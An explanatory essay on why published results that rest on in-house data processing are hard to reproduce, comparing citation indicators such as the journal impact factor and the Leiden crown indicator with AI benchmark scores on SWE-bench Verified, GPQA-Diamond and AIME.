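# Reproducing evaluation results that depend on in-house data processing: citation databases and third-party audits of AI models

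## How citation indicators and AI test scores are produced, and what it means to reproduce them

A citation indicator is a number computed from counts of citations to scientific papers. Universities, funders and governments use these indicators to compare journals, institutions and countries. The field that produces and studies them is called bibliometrics or scientometrics. For more than 30 years, the field's main data source was the Web of Science, a subscription database of papers and their reference lists. The Institute for Scientific Information (ISI) owned the database first, followed by Thomson, and Clarivate owns it now.

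An AI test score is usually the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Companies publish these scores when they release a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Third-party evaluators, organisations that are neither the model's developer nor its customers, run their own tests or check the developer's claims.

Producing a citation indicator or an AI test score involves cleaning, matching, filtering and classifying records before dividing one count by another. This work is in-house preprocessing when an organisation does it itself and outsiders cannot see all of it. An outsider who knows the formula behind a published result, and has even bought the same data, may therefore still be unable to reproduce the number.

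### From licensed records to a citation indicator

The Centre for Science and Technology Studies (CWTS) at Leiden University publishes the Leiden Ranking, which compares 1,594 universities, and documents how it is produced in enough detail to follow each step. CWTS starts with raw Web of Science records, which it licenses and processes itself. Other centres do the same, including France's Science and Technology Observatory (OST), whose researchers cannot post the records they use because the data are proprietary.

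To count a citation, a program has to link an entry in one paper's reference list to the record of the cited paper. For decades the Web of Science did this using the first author, abbreviated journal title, year, volume and starting page extracted from each reference. A wrong page number can prevent the link, and the citation is then not counted. In *Evaluation of the citation matching algorithms of CWTS and iFQ*, Olensky, Schmidt and van Eck (2015) took 300 articles, checked 3,975 references by hand and found that the Web of Science had failed to link 6.19% of the citations. CWTS's matching program missed 1.34%, and one from the Berlin institute iFQ missed 1.32%.

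The CWTS program first requires an exact match on all the details, then applies looser rules to the remaining references, for example accepting a surname that sounds the same and a year that is off by one. If a reference fits several articles, the program picks the one that already has the most citations. This rule favours well-cited papers, and readers of a published indicator would not guess it. An average error of 6% would matter little if it were spread evenly, but Olensky and colleagues cite earlier work by Moed in which the share of missed links reached 30% in some situations. They also report that most research groups had kept their matching programs unpublished, mainly to preserve a strategic advantage.

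Citation indicators also depend on what counts as a paper. The Leiden Ranking includes only articles and reviews, not editorials or letters, but someone has to decide each document's type. *Analysis of the Publication and Document Types in OpenAlex, Web of Science* (2024) reports that the Web of Science labels a document a review if the journal does, or if the word "review" appears in both title and text and the document has at least one reference. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (Mongeon, Hare and colleagues, 2025) compared 6.6 million records that appear in both the Web of Science and OpenAlex, an openly licensed database. OpenAlex listed 303,582 of them as articles or reviews where the Web of Science had another type, most often an editorial. In a hand-checked sample of these, OpenAlex was wrong 93.5% of the time. Only 8,998 records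 were articles or reviews in the Web of Science but not in OpenAlex, and the Web of Science was wrong in 68.8% of the sample checked. The two databases also disagreed on the publication year of 8.1% of articles and reviews. An article can have one date for its first appearance online and another for the journal issue, and whoever builds the indicator has to pick one.

CWTS then applies its own filter, keeping only papers that are in English and appeared in a "core" journal, one with an international scope and enough references to other core journals (CWTS Leiden Ranking, *Indicators*, 2025). This removes about one-sixth of Web of Science publications.

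Universities get credit for a paper based on the addresses listed on it, and hospital addresses are hard to assign. CWTS Leiden Ranking's *Universities* (2025) counts the Dutch university medical centres as part of their universities, but credits a paper from Massachusetts General Hospital, a teaching hospital of Harvard Medical School, to Harvard only if the paper also lists a Harvard affiliation. A bibliometric centre that treated hospitals differently would get a different total for Harvard from the same records. CWTS publishes its lists of core journals and affiliated institutions, so outsiders can see those two choices. However, its staff have not checked many of the rarest addresses by hand, and universities generally do not verify the result.

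Citation habits differ between fields, so most indicators compare a paper with others of the same field, year and type. This is called field normalisation, and it requires assigning each paper to a field. CWTS uses an algorithm that sorts papers into about 4,000 fields by their citation links. OST used to rely on the categories that the Web of Science gives to whole journals, and then moved each paper to the category most common among its references. Lahatte and de Turckheim (2024) found in *Impact of a reclassification of Web of Science articles on bibliometric indicators* that only 54% of papers kept their category. The indicator divides a paper's citations by the average for its category, and in applied mathematics that average rose from 6.81 to 8.49. A paper in that category with ten citations would therefore fall from 1.47 times the average to 1.18 times. Countries' overall scores barely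 changed, although their scores within mathematics, physics and several other disciplines did.

The last step is to count the papers, either fully or fractionally. Suppose a university has two papers. It produced the first alone, and that paper has twice the average citations for its field. The second has half the average for its field, and two of its five authors are at the university. Full counting gives each paper a weight of one, so the university's mean score is 1.25. Fractional counting divides the credit for a paper among its contributors, so the second paper has a weight of 2/5 = 0.4 and the mean is (1 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5) / 1.4, or about 1.57. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, argue that full counting cannot give properly normalised results. The Leiden Ranking's producers offer both methods and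 prefer fractional counting.

### From a list of tasks to an AI score

Three tests come up repeatedly in disputes over AI scores. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects, in which a model must change the code so that it passes tests hidden from the model. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour school contest from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

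An evaluator first fixes the task set, the exact list of items it will score after any exclusions. Exclusions can affect the score even when they are not meant to. The research organisation Epoch AI, in an account of why benchmarking is hard, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. The 23 missing tasks leave 4.6 percentage points of the full score undetermined.

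The evaluator then chooses a harness (often called a scaffold), the software that gives the model prompts and tools during a test, runs its actions and determines when to stop. Practice varies even for multiple-choice tests. Epoch AI looked at four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond and found that they worded prompts differently and set the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, at values from 0 to 1. When it varied both for one of OpenAI's open models, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, chance alone can produce that spread, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it changed nothing. The harness matters far more on programming tasks, where switching it changed some SWE-bench Verified results by up to 15%.

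A model's score can also depend on errors unrelated to its ability, as when the company hosting it rejects requests or cuts answers short. In an experiment comparing hosts, Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. For its published results, it normally makes sure that no errors remain before reporting a score. Both rules are sensible, but they can give the same model different scores. Similarly, if a model refuses to answer a question, the evaluator can count the answer as wrong, drop the question from the total, or let another model answer instead, and the final percentage doesn't show which.

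A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each answer counts as correct. For GPQA-Diamond, a short program typically searches the response for the chosen letter. Some other tests use a second model as the grader, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader can substantially change the score.

Finally, the evaluator averages the scores from repeated runs to reduce the effect of luck. That effect is large in a single run of an AIME paper, where each question is worth 6.7 percentage points. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond. A developer who published the best run instead of the mean would report a higher score from the same answers.

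On simple tests, these choices often make little difference. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores, for models released between 2023 and 2025, with scores from its own runs and found that most agreed closely. When two scores do differ, outsiders often cannot trace the cause because the people who published them left out the prompt and temperature.

### Direct and conceptual reproducibility

Five scientometricians from a 2017 workshop on reproducibility in Wuhan went on to study the obstacles to reproducing their field's results. *Exploration of reproducibility issues in scientometric research Part 1* (Waltman, Hinze and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes direct from conceptual reproducibility. Direct reproducibility means getting the same or nearly the same result with the same data, tools and method. Conceptual reproducibility means reaching the same conclusion with different data, tools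 or methods.

A direct check on a Leiden score would repeat CWTS's steps on CWTS's records. A conceptual check might count citations in another database and see whether the same university still ranks higher. Passing one check does not guarantee passing the other, since a team can perfectly repeat a badly designed calculation. The companion paper, *Exploration of reproducibility issues in scientometric research Part 2* (Velden, Hinze and colleagues, 2018), connects direct reproducibility with error, sloppiness and fraud in carrying out a study, and conceptual reproducibility with questionable methods and overstated claims.

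The evidence behind both papers is thin, as their authors acknowledge. They chose five recent papers, one for each of five types of study. Two authors read each paper, with a third reader for one, and looked for obstacles to reproduction. They did not try to reproduce any results because they lacked the resources. Five hand-picked papers cannot show how common an obstacle is, but the authors' way of sorting the obstacles has proved more useful.

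Some obstacles to reproduction are critical dependencies, where an outsider lacks the original data or a tool that the study relied on, and better reporting cannot make up for the lack. Others come from incomplete information, where a paper omits part of the procedure or the results, and better reporting would fix the problem. For each of the five papers, at least one reader complained of incomplete information. Schneider wrote in the slides *Reproducibility* that undocumented choices in data processing make any attempt at reproduction "hopeless". The two kinds of obstacle can overlap, since Waltman and colleagues concede that some procedures involve so much detail and unwritten know-how that documenting them fully is itself a challenge.

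The same distinction applies to AI test scores. A missing prompt or an unpublished list of excluded tasks is incomplete information, which a developer could supply in a page of text. A private task set or a model that the developer has withdrawn from service is a critical dependency.

For software, Waltman and colleagues distinguish four levels of access:

| Level | Software | Example | What an outsider can do |
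|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Custom software that the authors keep to themselves | – | Write it again from scratch |
| 1 | Commercial software | SPSS | Use it, after paying |
| 2 | Free software without open source code | CiteSpace | Use it, but rely on the documentation for how it works |
| 3 | Free software with open source code | Gephi | Use it and check the code |

The tools in the five papers covered all four levels. A harness that an AI developer never releases would sit at level 0.

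Waltman and colleagues found that the citation databases also lacked systematic version control, so later researchers could not retrieve a database's past states. A paper may give the date on which its authors collected the data, but that allows only an approximate repetition, because the database keeps changing. For example, Mongeon and colleagues mention that 8% of Web of Science papers from 2008 to 2012 had incomplete links between authors and their institutions, and that later updates brought the share below 1.5%. The updates improved the database, but anyone who had not saved an old copy could no longer exactly reproduce earlier counts by institution. The centres that keep in-house versions have such copies, which is one more reason they can recompute results that others cannot.

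### Recomputing a result and inspecting how it was made

Recomputing a result produces a second number to compare with the first, and anyone with the materials and skill can do it and judge for themselves. In an inspection, a trusted outsider examines the records, code, tasks or grading decisions and reports whether the producer made the number as described and whether the steps were sound. Everyone else has to rely on the inspector's report, and on the producer having shown the inspector what mattered.

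Inspection can find errors that recomputing from the same records would repeat. When Olensky and colleagues read the original articles behind their citation data, they found 29 citations in the Web of Science that did not appear in the citing articles. In one case, the database had recorded a reference to a neurobiology paper by Holland as a reference to a German sociology article by Hollstein. The CWTS and iFQ programs also accepted the false citations because they used the same records.

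AI tests have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. One task's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Rerunning the tests would have failed the same solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a similar audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the newer test's tasks were also broken. OpenAI has an interest in how its own models score, but the tasks it examined were public,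 so others could review them and dispute its findings.

A reviewer who only reads a program can find every step reasonable and never notice that running it gives a different number from the published one. Waltman and colleagues left open which check a given result needs. They asked whether the aim is to screen for error and fraud or to build confidence through independent repetition, and when it is acceptable to treat a tool as a black box whose code nobody reads. The choice also depends on what the producer is free to share. A database licence can stop a research centre from publishing its records, and privacy can stop a company from publishing its users' conversations, but a few outsiders may still be able to examine either under agreed terms.

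## The journal impact factor: editors who bought the data and got different numbers

A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent papers receive in a year. Eugene Garfield, the founder of ISI, proposed the idea with Irving Sher in 1963, and ISI began publishing the figures in *Journal Citation Reports* in the 1970s. Garfield wanted to help librarians decide which journals to buy, but the number went on to influence hiring, funding and where scientists send their papers (Larivière and Sugimoto, 2018, *The Journal Impact Factor*). In December 2007, three journal editors announced that they had bought the underlying data and could not reproduce the published figures.

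### The formula

The impact factor for 2016 is:

(citations made in 2016 to anything the journal published in 2014 and 2015) ÷ (citable items the journal published in 2014 and 2015)

"Citable items" are articles and reviews. The denominator excludes editorials, letters, news items and obituaries, but the numerator includes citations to them. Widely read commentary therefore raises a journal's impact factor. Larivière and Sugimoto found that *Nature* received 5,067 citations of this kind in 2016. Divided among its 1,784 citable items, these citations account for 2.8 points of its impact factor of 40.14. For *Cell*, which publishes less commentary, the same calculation gives 0.7 points out of 30.41.

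Larivière and Sugimoto regard the mismatch as a side effect of how the company counts citations. It searches reference lists for the journal's name and common variants without first identifying the paper cited, so the count includes citations to every kind of document.

### What the editors bought

By 2007 Thomson Scientific owned the Web of Science and *Journal Citation Reports* and sold citation data for individual journals. Rossner, Van Epps and Hill, editors at Rockefeller University Press, bought the data for the press's three journals and some of their competitors. They wanted to see which topics attracted citations, not to check the company's work.

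They reported their findings in an editorial in *The Journal of Cell Biology*, one of the three journals. Thomson's staff classified items by hand, and for every journal the editors examined, the data listed many items as citable that the editors considered commentary or news. Such errors enlarge the denominator and lower a journal's impact factor. The citation totals were also too small, for one journal 19% below the total in *Journal Citation Reports*. Calculating impact factors from the purchased data changed the ranking of several journals.

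Thomson's licence did not allow the editors to publish the comparison. Readers had to trust the editors' account because they could not see which journal had the 19% gap or how large the gaps usually were.

The editors asked Thomson for the data it had actually used. The company sent a second database, which did not match the published figures either. The editors concluded that Thomson could not or would not sell them the right data, and called the impact factor "ill-defined and manifestly unscientific".

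### Matching by title and matching by article

Thomson did have an explanation for the first mismatch. The staff of *Journal Citation Reports* matched each reference to a journal title, while the research group that had sold the data matched each reference to an individual article and dropped any whose volume, page or author was wrong.

Suppose a journal published 40 citable items in 2004 and 2005, and 100 references in 2006 name the journal and one of those years:

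| References made in 2006 | Counted by title | Counted by article |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct references to articles | 80 | 80 |
| 12 references to articles with a wrong page, volume or author | 12 | 0 |
| 5 correct references to editorials | 5 | 5 |
| 3 references to papers the journal never published | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |
| Total divided by 40 citable items | 2.500 | 2.125 |

The second total is 15% lower, although both groups started with the same reference lists. The true average for the journal's articles is 92 / 40 = 2.3, and neither result matches it. Matching by article misses real citations because of typing errors, and matching by title counts citations that belong elsewhere.

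Clarivate, the current owner, defends matching by title by arguing that every citation acknowledges influence, so a measure of a journal's influence should include all citations to its title. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the 12 faulty references, but not for keeping the last three. Vanclay (2012), in *Impact Factor*, found real cases of both kinds while checking citations to the journal *Forestry*. Seven references had a single wrong digit. Two others belonged to different journals, *iForest* and the Serbian *Šumarstvo*, but the Web of Science had recorded them under *Forestry*. Vanclay also pointed out that an editor could exploit title matching by citing papers that do not exist. Some journals receive only about 20 citations a year that count towards their impact factor, so one editorial with a list of invented references could double it.

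Titles can be ambiguous too. In the mailing-list thread *accuracy of Thomson data* (2007), from the same month as the editorial, the bibliometrician Loet Leydesdorff mentioned a 21.5% overcount for *Angewandte Chemie* that arose because authors cited both of its editions. He also described the opposite problem with the *Journal of Physical Chemistry*, which had split into parts in 1997, so nobody could tell which part should receive a reference to the old title. He still thought the company did an excellent job technically.

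Thomson's explanation is plausible for gaps of the size the editors reported. Larivière and Sugimoto examined six journals for 2016 and found that the share of citations naming the journal but matching no individual paper ranged from 7.6% for *Cell* to 16.4% for the *FASEB Journal*. Thomson's explanation does not account for the second database, which the editors had requested with the faulty references included.

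### *Current Biology* and the shrinking denominator

The editorial also raised a problem with the denominator. *Current Biology* had an impact factor of 7.00 in 2002, based on 1,032 citable items, and 11.91 in 2003, based on 634. Multiplying each impact factor by its denominator gives the number of citations:

- 2002: 7.00 × 1,032 ≈ 7,224
- 2003: 11.91 × 634 ≈ 7,551

Citations had risen by less than 5%. With the old denominator, the 2003 impact factor would have been 7,551 / 1,032, or about 7.3. Nearly all of the increase came from the smaller number of citable items, even though the journal was publishing more articles, according to the editors.

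*Deep Impact* (Brembs, Button and Munafò, 2013) compared the journal's counts of citable items for 2001 in two successive editions of *Journal Citation Reports*. The 2002 edition listed 528 items, and the 2003 edition listed 300. The contents of a volume already in print could not have changed, so someone had reclassified 228 items or otherwise recounted them. If the 2001 count had stayed at 528, the 2003 impact factor would have been 7,551 / 862, or about 8.8.

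Anyone with a subscription could do this arithmetic. The totals do not show which 228 items dropped out of the count, who asked for the change or whether it was justified. Brembs and colleagues note that Cell Press, part of Elsevier, had bought the journal shortly before and that its layout had not changed.

### Did publishers negotiate?

The Rockefeller editors wrote that some publishers negotiated with Thomson to have items reclassified in their favour. They only suspected this of *Current Biology*, because of the sudden jump in its impact factor. The best evidence that such talks took place comes from *PLoS Medicine*, whose editors published an account of their own discussions with Thomson in 2006. During those discussions, the journal's first impact factor could have been anything from 2 to about 11, depending on which items counted, and it ended up at 8.4. Brembs (2016), in *Just how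 widespread are impact factor negotiations?*, knew of no other journal that had disclosed such talks.

A large jump can also follow from a sensible correction. The impact factor of the *FASEB Journal* rose from 0.24 in 1988 to 18.3 in 1989, when ISI stopped counting its conference abstracts as citable items. Abstracts are neither articles nor reviews, so the later figure fits the definition better. Reclassification can also lower a journal's impact factor. Vanclay recounts that *The Lancet* divided its letters section in 1997 and began sending some letters to reviewers. The reviewed letters then counted as citable items, and the impact factor fell from about 17 to about 12.

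Brembs looked at how common favourable changes were using an analysis of 22 cell biology journals by Steve Royle, who recalculated their impact factors from available citation data. Whenever the two figures differed, the published one was higher, and for some journals many published articles were missing from the denominator. Matching citations by journal title would also make the published figures higher if Royle counted only citations linked to individual papers, so the missing articles are stronger evidence of favourable changes. Brembs thought the pattern was suggestive but said it proved nothing about negotiation and had many other explanations. He added that he was probably biased.

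The process could favour publishers even if nobody bargained, because a publisher has a reason to ask for a correction only when its impact factor looks too low. Earlier work by Moed and van Leeuwen, which Brembs cites, found that most corrections seemed to raise the figure. Thomson also classified whole sections of a journal at a time and revised the classification on request. *Citable Items* (2016), a post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, argues that this led to inconsistency between journals and inflated figures for elite ones.

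### Thomson's rebuttal and the editors' answer

David Pendlebury replied for Thomson within weeks, calling the editorial misleading and inaccurate. He denied that the company kept two separate databases and complained that the editors had not said how they intended to use the data. He also denied any negotiation, writing that publishers could ask Thomson to review how it had indexed their journals. Staff would then look at up to three years of content and usually apply any changes from the current year onward. If Thomson followed this procedure for *Current Biology*, the retroactive recount of the journal's 2001 volume must have been an exception.

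Pendlebury said of the formula that more than 98% of the citations in the numerator went to citable items. That may be true across all journals, but it understates how much citations to other items affect some of the best-known ones. In the six journals Larivière and Sugimoto examined, 2.3% to 9.0% of citations went to other items, with the highest shares in *Nature* and *Science*. Across all journals, impact factors with and without these citations were closely correlated (R² = 0.96), although the version without them also left out the unmatched references.

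Opinion on the rebuttal was divided. *Journal ranking disputes* (2008), a post on an information-research blog, called it "quite convincing", though the blogger still doubted that impact factors were of much use. A Stanford librarian whose comments the Rockefeller editors reprinted thought Thomson had conceded most of the charges.

In their reply, the editors accepted that there might be only one database, but groups within the company were evidently applying different filters to it. One filter removed faulty records that the published figures included. The editors said they had used the same method as Thomson, dividing the total citations by the number of citable articles. They argued that the citations for a given year should not change, so Thomson ought to be able to rerun its search and hand over the result. If it couldn't, they said, it was unable to repeat its own experiment. They ended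 by asking other publishers to put their citation data in a public database.

The Web of Science keeps revising old records, so the editors were wrong to assume that the data stay the same. Thomson could have avoided the problem by saving the search results behind each edition. Without a saved copy, even someone who reran the calculation honestly and competently might not have reproduced the published number.

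### Later attempts to recompute the figures

In 2011, Vanclay tried to reproduce impact factors using the ordinary search functions of the Web of Science. For *Forestry*, *Journal Citation Reports* gave 127 citations to 87 papers, an impact factor of 1.460. Vanclay's search found 143 citations, of which 125 were correct, and he could say only that the impact factor was between 1.3 and 1.5. The published figure for the *American Journal of Bioethics*, 3.986, was about twice the highest value he could get from the Web of Science. He concluded that the figures could not be reproduced exactly because of coding errors and because the database had changed since the company calculated them. He had chosen journals at the extremes, which makes errors easier to find, so his results do not show how large the usual discrepancy is.

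Larivière and Sugimoto had a licensed copy of the Web of Science that they could process themselves. For four journals in biochemistry and molecular biology, they collected the variant forms of each title and added references that named the journal but contained some other mistake. The middle column below shows their count of matched citations divided by the number of citable items, and the last column shows their full result.

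| Journal | Published impact factor, 2016 | Matched citations only | With unmatched citations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cell* | 30.410 | 28.255 | 30.575 |
| *Nature Chemical Biology* | 15.066 | 14.396 | 15.724 |
| *PLOS Biology* | 9.797 | 8.674 | 9.430 |
| *FASEB Journal* | 5.498 | 4.640 | 5.551 |

Matched citations alone give figures 4% to 16% too low, a shortfall much like the one the Rockefeller editors found. Adding the unmatched citations brings all four journals' figures within 5% of the published ones, and those for *Cell* and the *FASEB Journal* within about 1%. The figure for *Nature Chemical Biology* goes from 4.4% too low to 4.4% too high, so it gets no closer. Larivière and Sugimoto concluded that no separate database existed and that the impact factor "can be reproduced" with access to the data and careful cleaning. That is fair if "reproduced" means getting nearly the same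 result, but none of the four figures matches the published one to even one decimal place, and the company publishes three decimal places to avoid ties.

### What *Journal Citation Reports* discloses today

The company has since explained more of its method. *Casting a wide net* (Hubbard and McVeigh, 2011) describes how Thomson Reuters, as the company was then called, collected variant and ambiguous titles to build the numerator. Clarivate's *JCR Reference Guide 2025* (2025) says that its editors use more than two billion cited references to compile a dictionary of title variants, including misspellings, alternative abbreviations and numbered supplements. They add a variant only if they can link it unambiguously to one journal. Outsiders without the dictionary have to compile a substitute, as Larivière and Sugimoto did for four journals. The 2026 edition of the JCR covers 22,643 journals,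 according to Clarivate's *Advancing transparency and responsible journal evaluation* (2026).

A subscriber can use the published totals to check the division and spot a sudden change like the one at *Current Biology*. Recomputing the totals requires a licensed copy of the underlying records, and Larivière and Sugimoto's test suggests the result will be close but not exact. Their test predates several changes to the method, including Clarivate's addition of "Early Access" papers, which appear online before they are assigned to an issue. Anyone recomputing a recent figure has to follow Clarivate's rule on which year those papers belong to.

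Another change addresses the Rockefeller editors' complaint that *Science* was still getting credit for two retracted stem cell papers by Woo Suk Hwang, which other papers had cited 419 times by November 2007. Since the 2025 edition, Clarivate has excluded citations to and from retracted papers, but it still counts the retracted papers in the denominator. Suppose a journal has 200 citable items, 10 of them retracted, and 470 citations after the exclusions. Clarivate's rule gives 470 / 200 = 2.35. An outsider who removed the retracted papers from both counts would get 470 / 190 = 2.47.

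## The Leiden "crown indicator": what outsiders could check from a published formula

Until 2010, the best-known measure CWTS used to evaluate research groups was its "crown indicator". The formula had been public since the 1990s, and in 2010 two outsiders argued that it was wrong. They could make much of their case from the formula alone. But to show how much a better formula would change anyone's score, they needed figures that CWTS calculated from its own version of the Web of Science.

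### Two ways to average

Both the crown indicator and its replacement are field-normalised. A paper's expected number of citations is the average for its field, year and document type. At the time, CWTS took its fields from the Web of Science's journal subject categories.

The crown indicator's technical name was CPP/FCSm, for "citations per publication" over "mean field citation score". If cᵢ is the number of citations to paper i and eᵢ is the expected number, then for n papers:

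CPP/FCSm = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

The mean normalised citation score (MNCS), which replaced it, takes each paper's ratio first and then averages the ratios:

MNCS = (c₁/e₁ + c₂/e₂ + … + cₙ/eₙ) / n

Suppose a group has two papers with 10 and 2 citations, where the expected numbers are 10 and 1. The old method gives 12 / 11 = 1.09, and the new one gives (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5. A score of 1 is the world average, so the group is 9% above average by the old method and 50% above by the new one.

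In the theoretical CWTS paper *Towards a new crown indicator*, Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010) show that the old indicator is also an average of the papers' ratios, but weights each paper by its expected citations. In the example, the first paper counts ten times as much as the second: (10 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 11 = 1.09. The two methods agree if every paper has the same expected number of citations. They differ when a group's papers come from fields with different citation rates, or from different years, because older papers have had longer to collect citations.

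### The criticism and the data behind it

*Caveats for the journal and field normalizations in the CWTS ("Leiden") evaluations* (Opthof and Leydesdorff, 2010) argued that CWTS had broken the order of operations by adding before dividing, and that all papers should count equally. Averaging the ratios for individual papers would also give a standard error, so users could test whether a score differed significantly from the world average.

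Their first example came from a 1995 CWTS paper, which illustrated the method with four fictitious papers. These had 17, 4, 6 and 8 citations, against expected numbers for their fields of 23.7, 3.0, 4.1 and 4.1. The old method divides total citations by total expected citations, which gives 35 / 34.9 = 1.00. Averaging the four papers' ratios of actual to expected citations gives 1.37. Any reader could check this because CWTS had printed the expected values.

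The critics took a real example from the Academic Medical Center (AMC) in Amsterdam, where Opthof worked. A confidential report there rated 256 scientists using scores from CWTS. The critics analyzed 232 of them, who had 12,471 papers in total. One of the two critics had access to the publication data the scientists had supplied, and neither was among the scientists evaluated.

The expected number for a field is an average over every paper in dozens or hundreds of journals, and the critics said they could not calculate it without rebuilding CWTS's software. They therefore tested a related indicator from the same report, which compares each paper with others in its own journal. They could calculate journal averages from the Web of Science website, and did so for seven scientists.

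| Rank among the 232 | Papers, CWTS | Papers, critics | CWTS score | Old method, recomputed | Average of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26 | 23 | 2.18 | 1.99 | 2.03 |
| 14 | 38 | 37 | 1.86 | 1.52 | 1.74 |
| 26 | 22 | 22 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 117 | 36 | 32 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.50 |
| 118 | 32 | 37 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| 206 | 65 | 65 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 223 | 37 | 32 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

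The critics' recomputed scores correlate at 0.99 with those from CWTS but differ by up to 0.34. For five of the seven scientists, the two sides had different numbers of papers. The last two columns use the same data, so they show the effect of averaging alone. Two scientists who had tied at 1.03 came out at 1.50 and 0.93, although the critics' test found no significant difference between them.

The scientist ranked 206th, a professor of biomedical engineering, had a CWTS score of 0.58, which had raised questions at the AMC. The critics listed all 65 of the professor's papers with their citations and expected values, and pointed out that their own score of 0.91, with a standard error of 0.11, is indistinguishable from the world average. The difference in averaging method accounts for only 0.20 of the 0.33 between the two scores. The other 0.13 comes from differences in the data. For example,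 the critics included the professor's self-citations, which CWTS had removed.

### The reply from Leiden

CWTS replied within weeks. In *Rivals for the crown*, van Raan, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2010) rejected the argument about the order of operations. They correctly pointed out that the school rule is a convention for reading a formula and gives no basis for choosing one. The European Union's income per head, for example, is total income divided by total population, because averaging the national figures would count Malta as heavily as Germany.

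They also said that significance tests existed for the old indicator. In *Normalization, CWTS indicators, and the Leiden Rankings*, Leydesdorff and Opthof (2010) answered that the tests worked only for large sets of papers, and that CWTS's threshold of 0.2 for a significant difference was a rule of thumb.

Van Raan and colleagues at CWTS agreed there was no good reason for papers from highly cited fields to count more, and announced that they would switch to the average of ratios for field normalisation. They said they had been considering a change for some time, and noted that the critics had failed to mention Lundberg's 2007 proposal of the same method. They still saw reasons to give less weight to very recent papers and to letters, which take less work than articles. They were also undecided about normalisation by journal, the only kind the critics had tested at the AMC. In their rejoinder,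 Leydesdorff and Opthof mistakenly wrote that CWTS had accepted their criticism of journal normalisation, when it had accepted the criticism of field normalisation.

The two sides also disagreed about the AMC report. The critics had attributed it to CWTS and said it used 0.80 as the borderline for underperformance. Van Raan and colleagues replied that AMC staff had written it, that CWTS had not known of it until very recently, and that it described 0.80 only as below the world average. Other readers could not check who was right because the report was confidential.

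The critics had suggested from their seven cases that the old method systematically underrated low-ranked scientists. CWTS calculated both field-normalised scores for 204 AMC scientists with at least 20 papers each and found no clear evidence of this. Many of the biggest differences between the two scores came from very recent papers. One scientist, with 53 papers and 349 citations, scored 0.78 by the old method and 1.28 by the new one. Three of those papers, from 2006, had ten citations between them, on average more than eight times the expected number. They contribute at least 3 × 8 / 53 = 0.45 to the new score. When CWTS counted two more years of citations, many of these large differences disappeared.

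### Which average is right?

Henk Moed, lead author on the 1995 paper, had since moved to the publisher Elsevier. Moed (2010), in *CWTS crown indicator measures citation impact of a research group's publication oeuvre*, defended the old average by arguing that a group's papers form a single body of work. He argued that other scientists cite a few "flag" papers as symbols of the whole programme, so it should not matter which papers the citations go to. Their distribution does not affect the old indicator. In the two-paper example, moving one citation from the first paper to the second leaves the old score at 12 / 11 but raises the new one from 1.5 to (0.9 + 3) / 2 = 1.95. Moed's argument applies to groups with a coherent programme, and he thought a single score for a whole university made little sense anyway.

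Waltman and colleagues argued against the old indicator using an imaginary faculty that can buy new equipment for either its chemists or its physicists. Each department has 100 papers and is at the world average for its field, which is five citations per paper in chemistry and ten in physics. The equipment would raise the chemists' total from 500 citations to 900, or the physicists' from 1,000 to 1,600. That would put the chemists at 1.8 times their field's average, or the physicists at 1.6 times theirs. Yet under the old indicator, the faculty scores higher if it invests in physics (2,100 / 1,500 = 1.40) than in chemistry (1,900 / 1,500 = 1.27). Under the new indicator, the scores are 1.30 for physics and 1.40 for chemistry.

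They also showed that the old indicator can reverse a ranking when two groups of equal size each add an identical paper. Suppose group A has one paper with 3 citations where 1 is expected, and group B has one with 12 where 6 are expected. A leads by 3 to 2 under either method. Now each group adds an uncited paper with 2 expected citations. The old method puts B ahead, with 12 / 8 = 1.5 against A's 3 / 3 = 1, while the new one keeps A ahead by 1.5 to 1. Waltman and colleagues call an indicator consistent if it never reverses a ranking in this way. They proved that the MNCS is the only consistent indicator that equals average citations divided by expected citations when all the papers are in one field.

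Anyone who treats a group's work as a whole can reject the consistency requirement, so the proof does not refute Moed. But the old weights let differences between fields affect the score, which field normalisation is meant to prevent. The case for equal weights is weaker for papers of different ages, because a few early citations are a poor guide to a paper's eventual impact.

Most researchers came to prefer the average of ratios, although the field had not reached agreement, according to *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015). The commercial tools InCites and SciVal offer it under other names (*Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, 2018). Leydesdorff and Opthof reported in *Revisiting Relative Indicators and Provisional Truths* (2018) that the research centre ECOOM in Leuven was still using the old kind of indicator in 2018.

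### How much the scores moved

In an empirical companion paper with the same main title, Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010) calculated both indicators from Web of Science data. The table gives the correlations between them, first with all papers and then with the MNCS excluding papers that had less than a year to collect citations.

| Units compared | Number | Correlation, all papers | Correlation, newest papers left out |
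|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch chemistry research groups | 158 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Journals | 8,423 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Universities | 365 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Countries | 58 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

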